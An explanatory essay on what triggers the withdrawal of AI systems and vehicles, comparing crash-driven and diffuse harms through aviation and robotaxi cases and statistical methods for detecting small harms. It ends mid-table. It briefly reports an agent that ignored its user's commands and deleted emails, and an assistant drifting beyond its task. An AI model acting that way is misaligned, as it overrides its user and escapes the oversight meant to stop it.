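# Visible crashes and diffuse harms as triggers for withdrawing AI systems

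## What a rollback trigger is and why the kind of harm might matter

A rollback is the withdrawal, suspension or restriction of a system already in use, or its return to an earlier version. Aviation authorities carried one out when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and software companies do it on a small scale when they pull a faulty update. The option matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because tests before release do not catch everything. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use can produce failures nobody anticipated. Someone then has to notice the failure and roll the system back, which is easier to imagine after a crash than after a slight rise in wrong answers or in rents. Many of the harms that researchers expect from AI agents are of this less visible kind.

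In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, "recall" covers any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, and "withdrawal" covers any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain off the market. Rollback is a broader term that also includes milder steps, such as switching off one function or closing a service to some of its users, and either a company or a regulator can order one.

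A rollback trigger is the event or finding that causes someone to order a rollback. It need not be a harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a case from June 2026 in which the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that nobody had shown any harm.

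### Discrete and diffuse harm

A discrete harm has a date, a place and identifiable victims. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), suffered a small one in February 2026 after connecting an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent ignored her commands and deleted hundreds of emails until she physically intervened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only an attempt to delete them. It also gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction to seek approval during "context compaction", which condenses a long session to fit the model's working memory. The two records differ on the damage, but it was clear whose emails were at stake and which program was responsible.

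A diffuse harm is one spread so thinly over people or time that it shows only in totals or trends. For example, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A tenant who pays somewhat more each month cannot tell from the lease whether the algorithm raised the rent. Detecting the effect requires the rents of many buildings and an estimate of what they would have been without the algorithm.

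Diffuse harms can be serious. Chan and colleagues stress that even systems making low-stakes decisions can do damage that is destructive and hard to repair once it adds up. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a classification of such damage, describes societal harms by their "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character". Diffuse harm is not always easy to distinguish from discrete harm. If one model's defect makes ten thousand users lose an hour each, on different days, that could count as ten thousand small incidents, one large incident or a trend. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among their field's unsolved problems.

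### AI agents and the harms expected from them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools with little supervision. Tools such as a browser, a file system or a company's payment software let it take actions that an ordinary chatbot can only describe. Chan and colleagues name four properties that make a system more agentic: the operator gives it a goal without specifying how to reach it, its actions affect the world without a person in between, it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and its decisions build on one another over a long period. They give the example of a literature review, where someone using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, while someone using a more agentic system supplies only the topic.

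Agents can do discrete harm, as Yue found. Four diffuse harms are at issue alongside it.

Subtle errors are mistakes that look like competent work and each do little harm. Perez describes an ordinary, widely used assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies stopping it.

Manipulation means steering people's beliefs or wants in ways they do not notice. The legal scholar Kolt (2023) warns in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that systems that interact with millions of people could subtly shift a society's values and even affect political outcomes.

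Aggregate economic damage is loss in jobs, wages or prices that no single transaction accounts for. If a company hires fewer people because AI agents do part of the work, it breaks no rule and dismisses nobody, and the loss shows up only in employment statistics.

Organisations slowly lose oversight when they hand one function after another to agents, until people can no longer follow or correct what the agents do. Chan and colleagues add that the risk may be too small to concern any single party, even where it is serious for everyone together.

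### From harm to rollback in four steps

Decades ago, sociologists of law faced a similar question when they asked why so few injuries reach a court. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, asked readers to imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some of these people have cancer from the radiation, and some of those do not know it. Before an injury can lead to a lawsuit, the victim has to recognise it ("naming"), hold someone at fault for it ("blaming") and ask that party for a remedy ("claiming"). Only a small fraction of injuries get that far, and most drop out early.

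The path from a harm to a rollback has a similar build, with a decision at the end.

| Step | What it takes in | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Harm, or signs of it | A finding that something is wrong |
| Attribution | That finding | A particular system, with grounds for thinking it the cause |
| Pressure | The system and the account of what it did | Demands or costs that reach a body able to act |
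| Decision | Those demands and the evidence behind them | A rollback, a lesser measure or nothing |

Each step depends on the one before it, so losses compound. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time when the previous one had, only about two in five harms would lead to a rollback (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

A crash is easy to detect because it leaves wreckage and usually has a witness. AI companies use automatic filters and periodic log reviews to look for less obvious problems. Sidhu and colleagues warn that both the companies that build a system and those that use it may miss incidents with diffuse effects, so detection depends on the people affected noticing and reporting them. Records of more obvious misbehaviour are also incomplete. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relies mostly on public reporting, and METR says it cannot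 rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or never detected.

The definition of an incident also affects which harms people look for. One public repository that Sidhu and colleagues examine counts only "sudden" events that become public, while the OECD's definition allows for a series of events. The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to a "serious incident", defined as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes the duty as covering "serious incidents and widespread infringements", which leaves some room for harm to many people at once. A gradual decline in the quality of advice would still be hard to classify as either.

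Attribution means establishing that a particular system caused a particular harm. In an example from older research, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. To have a grievance, they first had to see this as a disease and then hold an employer or a manufacturer responsible for it. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish such a grievance from a complaint "against no one in particular", such as one about the weather or perhaps inflation. Complaints about higher rents and scarcer jobs can easily remain of that second kind.

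Pressure is anything that pushes a body with the power to act into doing so, such as lawsuits, press coverage, angry customers or questions in a legislature. If Kolt is right that the organisations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society, and so have limited reason to guard against it, the pressure has to come largely from outside them. A victim with a story can create some of it, but a million people who have each lost a little may have no reason to organise, and many of them will not know they have lost anything.

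The decision belongs to whoever has the power to halt the system, whether a regulator, a court, the developer or a customer. Perez breaks this power into four questions: what can technically be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. For AI agents, the answers often involve different parties because the developer, user and cloud provider each control part of the system. Even when authority is clear, people may not use it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

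Not every rollback passes through all four steps in order. Yue detected the problem, knew the cause and stopped the agent herself. A company that measures its own system's errors can go from attribution to decision before anyone outside complains.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The chain depends on there being a culprit to find, but some harms do not have one. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Misuse is harm from people using a system unethically, such as making fake videos for political disruption. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and the remedy is to change one party, either by making an engineer more careful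 or by denying a malicious user access.

They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. They illustrate it with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent and still debated reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to bring on and widen the war. The railways ran as intended and nobody misused them. To tell whether a risk is structural, they ask whether it would fall much if one party behaved differently. If it would not, they suggest asking, as with an avalanche, why the slope became so steep rather than what set it off. Their AI examples include the displacement of workers, the rise of monopolies and the erosion of privacy.

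The division into accidents, misuse and structural causes does not exactly match the division into discrete and diffuse harm. Subtle errors caused by a defect are diffuse accidents, and a deliberate campaign of manipulation is diffuse misuse. A discrete harm can also have structural causes, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure at the time to impress a new chief executive.

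Blame is the important point for rollback. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), observed that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. When no faulty act lies behind a structural harm, tracing its causes gives little basis for blaming anyone, and the case for withdrawing any one product is weaker. If ten companies' agents displace the same workers, withdrawing one company's agent may move the work to the other nine.

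### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that there is no rollback without a crash. The argument is that a crash is immediately obvious, can be traced to a machine, puts victims on the news and gives officials a reason for acting that they can defend in public. With a diffuse harm, each of these has to be achieved separately, against opposition from people who profit from leaving the system in place. Perez makes the more moderate claim that existing legal institutions can stop systems once harm is visible, but are much weaker when small harms must be stopped before they add up. If the first claim is right, agents could do diffuse damage for years without being withdrawn.

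According to the rival account, diffuse harms do lead to withdrawal where someone measures them, and crashes often do not. An early AI example of the first claim is the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022. Kolt reports that the moderators banned them because the average rate of correct answers was too low. No particular wrong answer set off the ban, and ChatGPT stayed in use everywhere else. The moderators were well placed to act because they could read the answers and needed nobody's permission to restrict what appeared on their own site.

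Perez used two language models to code incidents of AI harm from a public database and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. All of these incidents had become visible enough for someone to record them, so the finding counts against the idea that a known incident normally leads to a stop. The incidents range from deepfakes to vehicles, so the figure is not a rate for crashes.

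One good counterexample would disprove the claim if it is read literally. The more serious dispute is over how often diffuse harms lead to rollback, how long that takes and how much damage accumulates in the meantime. Much depends on whether a crash prompts rollback mainly through the information it provides or the shock it causes. If the main factor is information about whether a harm occurred and which system caused it, good measurement could provide the same information about a diffuse harm. But if the main factor is shock, a regulator could have a precise estimate of the damage and still face no pressure to act.

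## What set off the withdrawals of aircraft and driverless cars

People often picture a machine being forced out of service by a televised disaster in which passengers die and investigators trace the deaths to the machine. Six rollbacks between 2018 and 2026, two of airliners and four of driverless cars, let us check this picture. They also offer evidence on whether a crash prompts a rollback through the information it provides or the shock it causes.

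### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a type that had been in service for only 17 months. Suspicion soon fell on its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That sensor was faulty on the Lion Air flight, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down to correct a dangerously high angle that did not exist.

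The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let the aircraft keep flying. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to recover when the stabiliser on the tail moves by itself, but did not mention MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff completed a statistical analysis of the remaining risk. They projected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The projection covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, or roughly one fatal crash every two years. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake.

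The committee thought even this forecast too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the same failure, though FAA guidance allowed four, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no evidence that it had told the FAA.

The forecast went to an FAA review board on 11 December, and airlines continued to fly the aircraft. One reason was that the FAA used such forecasts to help decide how soon to require fixes. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency in August 2019, said this one was meant to help determine how quickly the FAA should require Boeing to fix MCAS, the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing later said the board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until then, and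 that Boeing's own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's.

The risk also looks much smaller over a few months than over 30 years. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years make about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years (15 ÷ 144,000). At that rate, the 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 had about a 2% chance of another crash in the roughly seven months between the analysis and the expected fix. This rough calculation depends on the same assumption about crews, but it helps explain how officials could read a forecast of 2,900 deaths and not stop any flights.

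FAA officials also put much of the blame on the Lion Air pilots. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's investigators that pilots were "part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to intervene. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Dickson later confirmed in writing that the FAA already knew about MCAS's role in the crash when it issued the directive. The agency believed that trained pilots could contain the software fault.

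Few people knew about the forecast, so few could have pressed for a different decision. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to tell the committee who had known of it at the time. The public first saw it in December 2019, when the committee released a copy.

By then another 737 MAX had crashed. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 came down six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA said its review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

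The next morning Boeing staff called Bahrami with new evidence. They showed him overlaid traces of the two flights, which matched closely. They also said investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami went straight to the acting administrator and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order that afternoon, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and 100 days after its own forecast.

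Unlike the forecast, the Ethiopian Airlines crash pointed to a shared cause for the deaths, since two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months are hard to attribute to chance. It also cast doubt on the assumption that reminding pilots would be enough, because the directive had been in force for four months.

How much evidence the FAA needed before grounding the 737 MAX remains in dispute. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the decision and found that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft soon after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The Associated Press (2023) reported that senior officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* says more mildly that the officials were waiting to obtain and interpret better data. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second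 crash* reports that officials were also frustrated that other countries had acted before they had data linking the crashes.

The FAA's behaviour therefore fits the view that crashes prompt withdrawals through the information they provide. The foreign authorities acted on much less information, but they may also have been responding to evidence rather than shock. Two similar crashes were already evidence of a common fault, and those authorities may have required less proof because being wrong could mean the loss of another full aircraft.

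### Uber and Cruise

Uber's case comes closest to the popular description. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's emergency braking was switched off, so it depended on an employee behind the wheel, who was looking down shortly before the impact. Uber halted testing in all four of its test cities the next day. On 21 March, the Tempe police released footage from the car's cameras. On 26 March, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test in Arizona, citing the footage in his letter.

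Uber stopped testing before the public had seen any film of the crash, so a death involving one of its driverless cars was enough to make the company stop. The footage may have had more influence on the governor, who had encouraged driverless testing in his state.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service across the country.

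The DMV found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not told the officials about the dragging.

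The DMV suspended Cruise's service before the public had seen footage of the dragging, so public horror at the footage cannot explain the decision. The missing footage affected whether the DMV could rely on Cruise's account of its own cars. A regulator that depends on a company for evidence has reason to stop the company's service once it doubts that evidence, even if the injury alone might have led to a milder response.

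### Rollbacks in which nobody died

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude. The pilots diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers, and that the problem affected a recent version of the software. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act on about 6,000 aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency order the same day. For most aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous software version, which took a few hours.

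This was a literal rollback, and film of the event played no known part in it. Engineers traced a single non-fatal incident to a software version, and the manufacturer and regulator treated it as a warning about every other aircraft with that version. Having an earlier version to return to helped. The 737 MAX had no safe earlier version of MCAS, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. A regulator can more easily justify acting on weak evidence when it can fix a fleet over a weekend than when it must take the fleet out of service.

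It was not new for aviation authorities to act before anyone had died. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner in 2013 after two battery fires.

Chinese regulators went further in 2026, restricting companies not involved in the triggering incident. In March, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped working in Wuhan. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), the authorities suspended new robotaxi licences in April and called for a safety review of the whole industry. Hundreds of Baidu's cars also came off the streets of Wuhan. The review ended in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by late July.

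Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause of the outage. Knowing whose cars had stopped was enough for the authorities to act, though they may also have had a technical explanation that they did not publish. Their decision to review every company suggests that they saw the outage as evidence of a problem with robotaxis in general, or at least wanted to check for one.

California's restriction on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, followed a series of near misses. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) reports that a Waymo safety committee began meeting on 20 April 2026 to review six events in which the company's cars had failed to recognise closures. Waymo kept offering freeway rides for about another month. It paused them in the same week that a passenger posted a video of a Waymo car behaving strangely in a construction zone, although SFist (2026) noted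 that the company did not cite a particular incident. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but the three incidents on 9 November happened after that update.

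On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. It said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly drove into zones where construction workers were present. Waymo says these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in other states as well, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, for which the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

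A video of the encounter with the Highway Patrol may have added to the pressure. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that it circulated widely on social media around the time of the ban. But the DMV stressed the danger of Waymo's cars repeatedly entering construction zones, which the video did not show. The department was also judging Waymo's failure to fix the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's complaint that the November incidents followed similar ones in May, despite the changes Waymo had made since.

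### Which properties the rollbacks had in common

The table compares the cases with the popular description. "Filmed" means the public could see footage of the event itself before the rollback, so pictures of wreckage do not count.

| Case | Fatal? | Attributable? | Filmed? | Who acted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes: 346 deaths on two flights | Yes, to MCAS, firmly after the Ethiopian Airlines crash | No, only the aftermath | Foreign authorities within 2 days of that crash, the FAA after 3; 135 days after Lion Air |
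| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes: one death | Yes, to Uber's test car, with an inattentive operator | Yes, but only after Uber had stopped | Uber after 1 day, Arizona's governor after 8 |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | No: one serious injury | Yes for the dragging; a human driver caused the first impact | No; the regulator said Cruise withheld footage from it | California DMV after 22 days, Cruise nationwide after 24 |
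| Airbus A320, 2025 | No: at least 15 people in hospital | Yes, to a software version | No known footage | Airbus and the European regulator after 29 days |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | No deaths or injuries mentioned by The Straits Times | To Baidu's fleet; cause undisclosed | No footage of the outage mentioned | Chinese authorities, the following month |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | No injuries or collisions, by Waymo's account | Yes, to Waymo's driving software | Yes, one of the two incidents the DMV cited | California DMV 6 days after the Burlingame incident |

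The clearest result is that a withdrawal does not require a death. Regulators or companies acted without a death in four of the six cases, and in California they acted without a collision. Withdrawals do not require film of the event either. The best evidence is the A320 reversion, which affected thousands of aircraft after an incident that few people outside the cabin had witnessed.

In every case the failure was attributed to a particular system, although the standard of evidence varied. The FAA wanted matching flight data before it grounded the 737 MAX. In Wuhan it was enough that the stopped cars all belonged to one operator. Knowing which system failed is much easier than knowing why, and it may be all a regulator needs to order an immediate halt. Even by this lower standard, it would be hard to attribute the higher rents and scarcer jobs described earlier to a particular system.

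The events also gave regulators reason to expect more like them. Vehicles that share software tend to share its faults, so an error in one car or aircraft is evidence about the rest of the fleet. This explains why a sudden loss of altitude on one flight could affect 6,000 aircraft, and why near misses could count against Waymo. By contrast, FAA officials who called the Lion Air crash a one-off were denying that it was strong evidence about future flights.

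### Fatal crashes that brought no rollback

All six cases were selected because they involved a rollback. A single rollback without a given property is enough to show that the property isn't necessary. But showing that attribution is sufficient, or how often crashes lead to rollbacks, would require also counting the crashes after which nothing was withdrawn.

One such crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road. The car was easy to identify, and news organisations around the world covered the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect or asking for a recall. Tesla did not withdraw Autopilot, but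 it changed the software so that drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of automatic steering until they parked.

The main difference from the Uber case was who was responsible for driving. Tesla told its customers to stay attentive and be ready to take over, so NHTSA could attribute the crash to the driver's failure to supervise the car. FAA officials had reasoned similarly about the Lion Air pilots. In both cases, regulators had less reason to blame the machine because a human was supposed to catch its mistakes. Uber also had someone behind the wheel, but she was its employee, and the company could suspend its test without taking anything away from paying customers.

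Waymo's record shows that physical harm does not reliably produce a stronger response than a near miss, even for the same company in the same state. In January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Two federal agencies opened investigations, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, but Waymo continued to operate on California's surface streets. The construction-zone incidents, which hurt nobody, led to a ban from the state's freeways. There were eleven of them in six weeks, some after a software update intended to prevent them, which makes a fault in the car harder to rule out than it is after a single collision.

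### Removing a system that is safer on average

Visible events can also lead regulators to withdraw a system that causes less harm than its replacement. Waymo's figures support this concern. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. A separate analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars.

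If the 82% figure is accurate and applies to every trip, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury-causing crashes where human drivers would have 100. If a regulator withdrew the cars and the passengers went back to human drivers, there would be 82 more crashes. None would appear to be the regulator's fault, because each would be an ordinary road accident with its own driver to blame. The withdrawal would therefore cause diffuse harm in response to near misses that were recorded on video.

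This is a serious argument, but the averages do not settle the question about freeways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, so only about six months of the record, which runs to the end of June, include public freeway service. Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. Miles driven by an older version are weaker evidence about the current one. Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison. At the usual US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, about three deaths would have occurred if humans had driven the same distance.

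Cars with a low average crash rate can also pose a serious danger in one setting. Construction workers on a closed lane have little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed, and they get no benefit from the crashes that Waymo avoids elsewhere. The DMV limited its order to freeways for this reason and left Waymo's surface-street service in place. Such a restriction loses much less of the average safety benefit than withdrawing the whole fleet would.

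Averages can also make a system look safer than it is. When NHTSA closed its investigation of the Tesla crash, it reported that the rate of crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed its automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, obtained the data and reported in 2019 that most of the cars lacked the mileage records needed for the comparison. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had gone up.

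## Detecting a small harm and tracing it to a system

The dispute over Tesla's airbag data was about whether the available records could reveal the effect of automatic steering at all. Airliner crashes are so rare that two can be strong evidence of a fault. But detecting a slight rise in a common misfortune can take data on hundreds of thousands of people, and even then it may be impossible to tell which of them the system harmed.

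### Why two crashes were strong evidence

The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes before it was grounded. Its fleet had grown to 387 aircraft in about 22 months. If the fleet grew steadily and each aircraft made four flights a day, the type made roughly half a million flights in that time. Modern airliners typically have one fatal accident per five million flights, so if the MAX had been as safe as they are, the expected number of fatal accidents would have been 0.1.

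The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of rare, independent events for a given average. If the average is λ, the probability of no events is e^(−λ) and the probability of exactly one is λe^(−λ). Subtracting both from 1 leaves the probability of two or more:

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The chance of at least one crash was about 9.5%, so it was not absurd for FAA officials to call the Lion Air crash a "one-off". The chance of at least two was about 0.5%. The inputs are rough, but doubling the expected number of accidents would raise the second figure only to 1.8%.

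This is the chance of two crashes if the aircraft was safe. The chance that the aircraft was safe is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely a serious fault seemed beforehand.

The 0.5% figure also calls for caution because the 737 MAX was chosen for this calculation only after it had crashed. If 20 aircraft types had each had a 0.5% chance of two crashes, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would have been about 9%. A fairer test starts after the Lion Air crash, which had already singled out the 737 MAX. On the same assumptions, the fleet made about 180,000 flights over the next 132 days, so the chance of another fatal crash was about 3.6%. That is weaker evidence than 0.5%, but investigators also had the matching flight data, which coincidence would not explain.

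### How many people it takes to see a small harm

Now imagine an AI agent that helps people manage their money. Without it, 1.0% of them miss a debt payment in a given year, and with it 1.1% do. The cleanest way to find out is to give the agent to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare them. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

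Here p is the share of people with the bad outcome, averaged across the two groups, and δ is the difference between the two groups' shares. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ (its power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (its significance level).

The 16 comes from those two choices. The standard error, the typical amount by which the gap between the groups varies by chance, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to exceed that limit in 80% of tests, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

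For the money agent, p is 0.0105 and δ is 0.001:

16 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 166,000 people in each group

One group would have about 1,660 missed payments and the other 1,826. If 100 million people used the agent, the same difference in rates would mean 100,000 more people missing a payment each year. Yet a trial with 50,000 people in each group would fail to detect it about two times in three.

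Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so small effects quickly become impractical to measure. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.05% would take about 650,000 people in each group, compared with about 2,400 for a rise from 1% to 2%.

A large AI company may well have enough users for such a test, but it often lacks data on the outcome. Its servers record the conversation with the agent, while the missed payment appears months later in the files of a bank that does not know its customer was using an agent.

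### When the comparison group disappears

Without a randomised test, researchers can compare people who chose to use the agent with people who did not, but the two groups will differ in other ways. People who want help with their money may already have more debt, which could easily account for a 10% difference in missed payments. Adding more people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

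As a system spreads, it becomes harder to find comparable people it hasn't affected. If 99% of a country uses it, the remaining 1% may still include hundreds of thousands of people, but they are unlikely to be typical. Many may be very old, distrust technology or work for employers that ban the system. The system may also affect people who never use it. A jobseeker who avoids AI still competes with applicants who rely on it, and a tenant whose landlord sets rents by hand may still pay more because other landlords' algorithms have raised market rents.

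Once everyone is exposed to a system, the main comparison left is with the past. Other changes over the same period, such as a recession or higher interest rates, could also explain any difference. Providers can keep a better comparison for a while by releasing the system in some regions before others, or for longer by withholding it from some people as a holdout group.

Frequent updates can make a harm harder to detect. Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the money agent every three months and only one of the year's four versions does harm. If researchers average over the whole year, the rise shrinks from 0.1 to 0.025 percentage points, and they need about 2.6 million people in each group, more than 15 times as many. They can avoid this by analysing each version separately, but only if someone recorded which version each person used. The provider may also have retired the harmful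 version by the time the data on missed payments are available, and a finding against that version would be weak evidence about its replacement.

### Monitoring as the data arrive

A provider does not have to wait a year to analyze its data, but it should not just repeat an ordinary significance test every few weeks, because each repeat raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

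The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test, which permits a check after every single case. For the money agent it works as follows:

1. Choose two rates to tell apart, here the normal rate of 1.0% and a harmful rate of 1.1%.
2. Give each user a score for how much better the harmful rate explains the outcome. A missed payment adds ln(1.1/1.0), or about 0.095. A user who misses no payment subtracts about 0.001.
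3. Keep a running total.
4. Stop and conclude that there is harm if the total reaches 2.77. Stop and conclude that the rate is normal if it falls to −1.56.

The error rates the provider accepts determine the limits. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the harm, the limits are ln(0.80/0.05) and ln(0.20/0.95).

If the true rate is 1.1%, this test ends after about 39,000 users on average. A test with the same error rates and a size fixed in advance would need about 63,000. Both numbers are far below the earlier 166,000 per group, mainly because these tests assume the normal rate is exactly 1.0% and so need no comparison group. That assumption is risky because if a recession pushed the normal rate up to 1.1%, the provider would probably get an alarm about a harmless agent.

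Wald's test ends when the total reaches either limit. That suits the inspection of a batch of goods, but an AI agent can pass the test and become harmful after the next update. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the same scores but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long run of good results cannot hide a later deterioration. The chart signals an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

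A low threshold catches harm sooner but produces more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the money agent if the provider learns the outcomes of 10,000 users a day.

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms at the normal rate | Delay in detecting a rise to 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
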